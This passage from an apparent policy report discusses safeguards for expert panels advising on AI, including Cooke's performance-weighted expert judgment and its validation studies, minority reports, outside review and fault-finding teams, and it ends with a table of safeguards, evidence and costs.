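| Product | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Weight | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% |

A and B get almost equal weight because A's better calibration offsets B's narrower ranges. C sounds the most certain but gets almost no weight because six of the ten true values fell outside C's ranges.

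Suppose the real question is how many months it will take AI to learn a certain job. A's answer implies a 20% chance that it will take less than a year, B's implies 10% and C's implies 90%. Equal weights give a combined chance of 40%, while Cooke's weights give about 15%.

The weights depend a good deal on luck. If two of the true values that fell below B's middle estimates had fallen above them, B's calibration would have been 0.83 and B's weight 67%. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between reasonably well-calibrated experts.

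### How well the weights perform

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that these weights beat equal weights in all but one of 33 studies. But they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which is an easy test.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, made the test harder. They collected 49 studies with 530 experts, set the weights using about 80% of each study's test questions, and scored the combined answers on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two systems were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in five million times.

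The advantage of Cooke's weights came from narrower answers. Their average calibration score was worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A government that cares most about not being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke was also testing his own method, although the data are public and anyone can repeat the analysis.

The same paper suggests an improvement that requires no test questions: combining experts' full ranges instead of averaging only their middle estimates, as panels often do. Averaging the middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with the best performance weights. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were.

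In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their median estimates averaged 533. The true number was 200, close to the median of their combined distribution.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) finds that the calibration score can fail well-calibrated experts when the test questions are related. The score assumes that the questions are independent, but one surprise can make an expert wrong on many of them. In simulations with related questions, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If an AI panel's test questions were all about next year's benchmark scores, one unexpected advance could make every careful expert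 look poorly calibrated.

Good test questions are also hard to find. An expert who is right about benchmark scores may have no special insight into how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and nobody can write questions with known answers about that. Cooke and colleagues say the hardest part is finding analysts who can run the method and explain it.

Cooke's method has a more basic weakness as a protection against capture. An expert with shares in a developer can answer every test question honestly, earn a high weight and then slant the one answer that matters to the company. The method is good at identifying overconfident experts, but an authority still needs to know what financial interests each expert has.

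### Minority views, outside review and fault-finding

Publishing minority views counteracts the pressure to agree. The InterAcademy Council wanted the IPCC's lead authors to document that they had considered the full range of serious scientific views. The UN AI Panel also allows dissent, but Tucker and colleagues complained that its July report noted only that "no member endorses every point". A minister reading that can see that members disagreed, but not what they disagreed about.

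A panel that collects separate estimates could publish all of them without names. This would take almost no extra time, and a junior member wouldn't have to oppose a co-chair in public. However, a government could quote the one outlying estimate that suits it. There is little evidence on whether minority reports lead to better decisions.

Outside review can catch errors from any source, but only if authors act on it. Reviewers had questioned the passage about Himalayan glaciers before the IPCC published it. Environmental Protection's *IAC Recommends Basic Reform of IPCC Management Structure* (2010) reported that the council judged the review process thorough but wanted stronger enforcement of the rules. In particular, the council urged the review editors to use their full authority to make sure authors dealt with every comment.

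Full review takes months, which is too long for an emergency brief. A quicker version is to have a second team spend a few days on the draft with the sole job of finding faults. For the brief on the Hugging Face incident, that team could have included a lawyer and an economist.

A review team chosen by the panel's leaders could go easy on them, and authors could acknowledge its objections without changing anything. Publishing the team's main objections with the authors' replies would plausibly make both harder, but there seems to be no good test of this on an international expert panel.

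The officials who receive the advice also need rules. ICCL asked the Commission to set a deadline for the AI Office to deal with the EU panel's requests, and to publish each decision with reasons. Otherwise even a well-protected panel could ask for a company's documents and hear nothing for months, and the public might never find out.

In the table below, "tested" means researchers have compared results with and without the safeguard. "Customary" means expert bodies use it or reformers recommend it, but there is no good evidence of that kind.

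| Safeguard | Main source of capture or error | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public declarations | Companies and donors | Tested in laboratories, with mixed results | Experts' privacy |
| Exclusion | Companies | Customary | Talent, especially in narrow fields |
| Testimony without a vote | Companies | Customary | Some time, and help with drafting |
| Recusal | Companies and governments | Customary | Low, unless the conflict affects most questions |
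| Waiting periods | Future employers | Customary | Talent, or pay during the wait |
| Term limits | Schools of thought and secretariats | Customary | Experience |
| Pooled funding | Governments and foundations | Customary | Possibly smaller donations |
| Separate estimates | Schools of thought and dominant members | Partly tested: combining full ranges beats averaging middle estimates | Time and a facilitator |
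| Cooke's weights | Overconfident experts | Tested on 49 studies, by the method's inventor and colleagues | Time and skilled analysts |
| Published minority views | Schools of thought and pressure to agree | Customary | A less clear message |
| Outside review | All sources | Customary | Weeks or months |
| A fault-finding team | Schools of thought | Customary | Days, and more experts |
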